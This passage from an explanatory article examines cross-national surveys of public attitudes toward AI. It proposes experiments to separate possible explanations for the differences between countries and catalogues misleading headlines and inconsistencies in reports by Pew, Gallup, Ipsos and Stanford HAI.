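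The United States and Singapore are in the same group, so broad differences in values, such as how secular a society is, are unlikely to explain why Singaporeans are keener on AI. Their faith in science could still differ. In this group, people with one standard deviation more faith in science than others in their country were about 14 points more likely to call AI good. At that rate, faith in science would explain the whole 27-point gap in Pew's 2019–20 interviews only if the average Singaporean were 1.9 standard deviations above the average American, with more faith in science than about 97% of Americans. A difference that large is hard to believe, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

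### Data that could separate the explanations

Adding more countries to the comparison won't show which explanation is right, because the explanations overlap. Singapore, for example, has high trust in government, heavy AI use and a strong economy. With 37 countries and at least five such explanations, many combinations would fit the national averages about equally well.

It would help more to ask the same people about trust and concern, which Pew measured in separate American samples in 2025, along with general trust in government, their own job security and the state of the economy. Researchers could then check whether Americans who trust their government as much as Singaporeans do, and feel as secure in their jobs, are also as positive about AI.

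A change of president offers a way to test whether trust in government affects opinions of AI. The winning party's supporters usually become more trusting of the federal government, and the losing party's supporters less so. If trust affects opinions of AI, concern should fall in the first group and rise in the second, even though job prospects haven't changed for either. Overall concern hardly changed between Pew Research Center's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025, before and after a change of president, but opposite shifts in the two parties would cancel out in national figures, so the test requires figures for each party.

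Experiments can separate these explanations better. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024 that presented different scenarios for how AI would affect jobs. People were most in favor of strict rules for AI at work when it eliminated jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and support fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenario shifted opinion among voters on the left and the right, and it mattered more than ideology. This is better evidence that jobs affect attitudes than any comparison of countries, but it concerns regulation, and people can want strict rules for a technology they like.

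The same method could show why countries differ. A pollster could ask people in Singapore and the United States how they feel about AI at work, first telling half of each sample to assume that nobody will lose their job. If the gap between the countries were 30 points without that assumption and 10 points with it, different expectations about jobs would account for about 20 points of the gap. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for that 20-point change would be about 9 points.

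Flanders and Nungsari propose a similar experiment that describes the same AI system to everyone but varies who runs it, who owns it, who benefits and how much control humans keep. If Americans were as positive as Singaporeans about a system run by an institution they trusted, that would be strong evidence for the trust explanation. If the gap between the two countries stayed the same, low trust in Washington would probably explain only a small part of it.

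## How headlines about these surveys mislead

Most misleading headlines about AI surveys are based on accurate numbers. Usually, a journalist has turned a result from 25 or 37 countries into a claim about "the world", or described a single measurement as a change. Pollsters and AI companies make some of the same mistakes in their own headlines. A White House adviser used one of the most quoted comparisons to attack campaigners who warn about AI.

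### Americans "lead the world"

In October 2025, Axios headlined its story on Pew's 25-country study "Americans lead the world in AI anxiety". The headline is mostly right about Americans, because no country had a larger share of people who were mainly concerned about AI. But Italy had the same share, as Axios acknowledged in the story, and Australia, Brazil and Greece were too close behind to rank.

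"Anxiety" is also stronger than what Pew measured. Someone who is slightly concerned about AI and not at all excited counts as "more concerned than excited", just like someone who is terrified of it.

Country rankings also hide differences within countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 47% of British women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of British men. British women were almost as concerned as Americans, and the gap between women and men in Britain was larger than the gap between Britain and the United States.

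The article has some smaller errors. Axios said the 28,333 people surveyed outside the United States came from 25 countries, but they came from 24. It also said Pew had interviewed them by phone, although Pew interviewed people face to face in many countries, including India and Brazil. Axios reported that "60% of people" had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, but that figure is a median across countries, not a share of people.

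The next day, the technology site eWeek ran almost the same headline, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025), which made the claim sound like Pew's own conclusion. Pew had written only that roughly half of adults in five countries, including the United States, were mainly concerned about AI.

Tangermann, writing for the online magazine Futurism, used the same data to make nearly the opposite point. He wrote that much of the rest of the world was "growing deeply concerned" as well. He was right that people in other countries were concerned too, but one survey can't show that concern is growing, and Pew didn't ask how deep it was. In a typical country, only about a third of people were mainly concerned.

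### Asia's "surge"

In April 2026, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, published *AI Optimism Surges in Asia, Unlike in the U.S.* (Chandran, 2026). The article opens with attacks on the homes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center. Chandran contrasts this violence with "a very different tone from the rest of the world". Two attacks, though real, are not evidence of what most Americans think.

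FlowingData, a blog about data visualization, quoted the article's main figures. The share of people who said AI products and services made them excited was 38% in the United States, 84% in China, 80% in Indonesia, 79% in Thailand and 77% in Malaysia. The quoted passage attributes these figures to a Stanford study, but Ipsos conducted the survey and Stanford HAI republished the results. Readers who know that Ipsos ran the survey can look up its methods and learn that its respondents mostly come from online panels.

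The Ipsos data show a contrast between Americans and Southeast Asians, but "Asia" is too broad a label. The quoted figures omit Japan, which Stanford HAI describes as having some of the lowest agreement rates on the survey's statements about AI. They also omit India, where nervousness rose more than in any other country.

"Surges" is harder to defend. The table shows the changes that Stanford HAI reports from the Ipsos surveys.

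| Statement about AI products and services | Where | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make me excited | Average of all countries | 2024 to 2025 | −1 point |
| They make me nervous | Average of all countries | 2024 to 2025 | +2 or +3 points |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | Average of all countries | 2024 to 2025 | +4 points |
| They will profoundly change my life | Malaysia | 2024 to 2025 | +9 points |
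| They have more benefits than drawbacks | Germany | 2022 to 2025 | +12 points |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | France | 2022 to 2025 | +10 points |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | China | 2022 to 2025 | +9 points |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | Great Britain | 2022 to 2025 | +5 points |

Stanford HAI wrote that optimism in Southeast Asia had "edged up". Malaysia's 9-point rise is the closest to a surge, but it was in the share of people who expect AI to change their lives, and people can expect that without looking forward to it. Over three years, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI grew faster in Germany and France than in China, though Germany and France started lower and had more room to rise.

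The gap also predates ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed saw AI as good for society.

FlowingData said the differences in excitement seemed related to trust in government regulation. China, which has the highest excitement figure cited, can't be used to check this because it is missing from Stanford HAI's chart of trust. Japan is a counterexample, at least for worry. Only 32% of Japanese people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, about the same as in the United States, yet far fewer Japanese people than Americans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

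Ipsos used a similar headline, *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026), for a press release from its Malaysian office. This headline describes the level of optimism rather than a rise in it. The release also includes a less optimistic finding, that Malaysians have mixed views on whether AI will bring broader economic benefits.

### Job losses and optimism in the same week

On 17 September 2026, Lippert and three colleagues at Pew published their results under the headline "Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth". Five days later, Diego-Rosell published Gallup's results under the headline "AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use". Someone who read only the headlines might think one of the pollsters had made a mistake.

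The Pew and Gallup headlines can both be right because the surveys asked about different things. Pew's headline is about the number of jobs in a country over the next 20 years, while Gallup's is about how people feel now and what they expect AI to do for them. The answers of a teacher who enjoys planning lessons with a chatbot but expects fewer jobs for her students would fit both headlines.

Some people must hold both views if the two surveys are accurate. In a country that matched both medians, 72% would feel something positive about AI and 46% would expect fewer jobs. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% would have to be in both groups. (This assumes that everyone in the country has heard of AI, since Gallup asked only those who had.)

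News stories about Pew's results varied in accuracy. TechSpot wrote that "Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market", but the median across countries was 46%, which means that in at least half of them, no more than 46% of people expected this. TechSpot correctly added that Americans were among the most pessimistic. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) was more accurate because it compared the two groups without calling either a majority.

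Gallup's results led to a different set of problems:

- Chalfant's headline in Semafor, "Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI", could easily be read as a rise since an earlier survey. Gallup had no earlier World Poll figures on AI. The article itself correctly explains that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries.
- GZERO Media promised to explain "why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US". The survey covered 37 countries, and India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, was not among them. Gallup also didn't know why people in those countries differed.
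- Gault's headline was that Americans fear AI but "love it anyway". The evidence for love is that many Americans use AI often, and people can use a tool every day because their job requires it. He also wrote that positive feelings grew as adoption increased in a country, which describes a comparison between countries as a change over time.

Begeek did better with a headline saying that even daily users in the United States remain worried. The headline is limited to one country, and the survey found that 68% of daily users there were worried.

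### Errors in Stanford's AI Index

Journalists often get these figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which also contains mistakes. Its 2026 chapter on public opinion has a PDF version and a shorter web version, and as of November 2026 the two were inconsistent in several places.

| Subject | PDF | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where over 80% expect AI to change their lives profoundly | China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in the highlights; no China in the main text | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore |
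| Singaporeans who trust their government to regulate AI | 81% | 81% in the text, 91% in a chart description |
| Share of US work hours that experts expect generative AI to assist by 2030 | 80% in the highlights, 18% in the main text | 18% |
| Countries where over 80% of employees regularly use AI at work | India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | The same five plus Egypt |

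China may have disappeared from the first list because the highlight is about Southeast Asia, which doesn't include China, or because of the footnote about China's data, which Ipsos supplied separately. Its removal doesn't show that the Chinese figure was wrong.

Singapore's correct figure is almost certainly 81%. That number appears in the PDF's highlights, main text and chart, so the 91% looks like a typo in the description written for people who can't see the chart.

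The figure for work hours is the most serious error, because anyone who quotes the PDF's highlights will give the experts' median forecast as 80% instead of 18%. The rest of the chapter shows that 18% is right. The public's median forecast was 10%, and the chapter puts the experts 8.2 points higher. It also reports that the top tenth of expert forecasts started at a little over 40%, so the median can't have been 80%.

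Other passages could mislead a hurried reader. The PDF includes China in a list of "several European countries" where optimism has risen. According to a chart description on the web page, experts and the public agree that AI will affect jobs and the economy positively, but only 23% of the American public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, and 21% on the economy.

The PDF also reports that over 60% of people in South Korea and Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but in Pew's 2026 study, 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs. The chart beside the PDF's claim shows answers to a different question, whether innovation or regulation matters more, so readers can't use it to check which figure is right.

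The chapter reports that Americans had the lowest trust in their government to regulate AI of any country surveyed. The American figure was 31%, but Japan's was 32% and Hungary's 33%. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people in 30 countries, or about 770 per country. With random samples of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two countries would be almost 5 points, so any of the three could be the lowest.

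### China's optimism as a political argument

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Stanford HAI's figures to argue that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

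Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on catastrophic risks from AI to a few wealthy donors. Many of them were linked to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. She said the largest funder by far was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could bring enormous benefits but posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the donors emphasize. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

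Adelstein's first point looks weaker now than it did in 2025, since 73% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. But the poll doesn't show that this is their biggest worry.

A bigger problem with Sacks's argument is that two percentages can't show where an opinion came from. Italians, Australians and Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, so a campaign aimed at the American public can't be the whole explanation. Campaigners may still have made some Americans more worried. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the campaigners' messages with similar people who hadn't.

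At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks used the same gap to argue against regulation. He said that optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries, which is broadly correct, and warned that the United States could fall behind if states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

The survey doesn't support that second step, because it measured opinions of AI products, not the effects of laws. Someone who wanted stricter rules could also find support in the AI Index. In a survey covering all 50 states, 41% of Americans expected that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far. Neither result shows which policy would work better.

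Bove points out that unease about AI isn't confined to one party, since Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also called for limits on data centers. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, written after Sacks had left his post, the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that China is catching up, but not because the United States regulates AI too much. Marcus was responding to Sacks's policy views, not his use of the poll.

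Analysts have also used the optimism gap to argue for selling more American technology abroad. *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares optimism about AI products with an International Monetary Fund index of countries' readiness to adopt AI. Emerging economies are more optimistic than rich ones but less prepared, and CSIS proposes partnerships with the United States to close the gap in preparedness.

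That may be good policy, but the comparison is shaky if the optimism figures come from online panels, as Ipsos's do. These panels mostly reach city dwellers with internet access, while the index rates whole countries, including places with poor access. Some of the gap between optimism and readiness would then exist only because the two measures cover different populations.

### Seven recurring errors

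Headlines can make a correlation look like a cause. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025), by Google's president of global affairs, described an Ipsos and Google survey of 21,000 people. AI use had risen ten points to 48%, and attitudes had become more positive. The headline is accurate if it means only that both went up.

AI Expo Africa's *Google's study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved* reproduces a later, stronger claim from Google that familiarity "continues to create optimism". The evidence is that 53% of all respondents were more excited than concerned, while 69% of AI users and 86% of frequent users were excited. These figures would look the same if people who were already keen on AI used it more.

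Headlines can also mislead by reporting only half of a mixed result. Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%). A headline that mentioned only their nervousness or only their excitement would be accurate but misleading.

The table lists these errors along with the others found in the headlines above.

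| Error | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few countries stand for "the world" | GZERO Media on Gallup's 37 countries | Which large countries are missing? |
| One side of a mixed answer | "Young people are the most nervous about AI" | Could people give both answers, or choose a middle one? |
| A ranking within the margin of error | Axios on Americans leading the world | How close are the next few countries? |
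| Spliced surveys | CSIS's comparison of optimism with readiness | Do both numbers describe the same people? |
| A cause read into a correlation | Google on familiarity creating optimism | Could the influence run the other way? |
| A level reported as a change | Chandran on optimism surging in Asia | What was the figure a year earlier? |
| A median reported as a majority | TechSpot on "most of the world" | Is it a share of people or the middle country's result? |

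Headlines can avoid all seven and still be interesting. Roser's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" covers only one country and one comparison, and he checked it against five surveys. "No matter how you ask" is a slight exaggeration, because pollsters could ask in many other ways.

Axios's headline needs more repair. With the 2026 figures, including the American ones in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), an accurate version would be:

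**About half of Americans are mainly concerned about AI, as in Australia, Brazil and Canada**

This version is about twice as long as the original and less dramatic. The first sentence of the story should add that another 37% of Americans are equally concerned and excited, and 9% are mainly excited.
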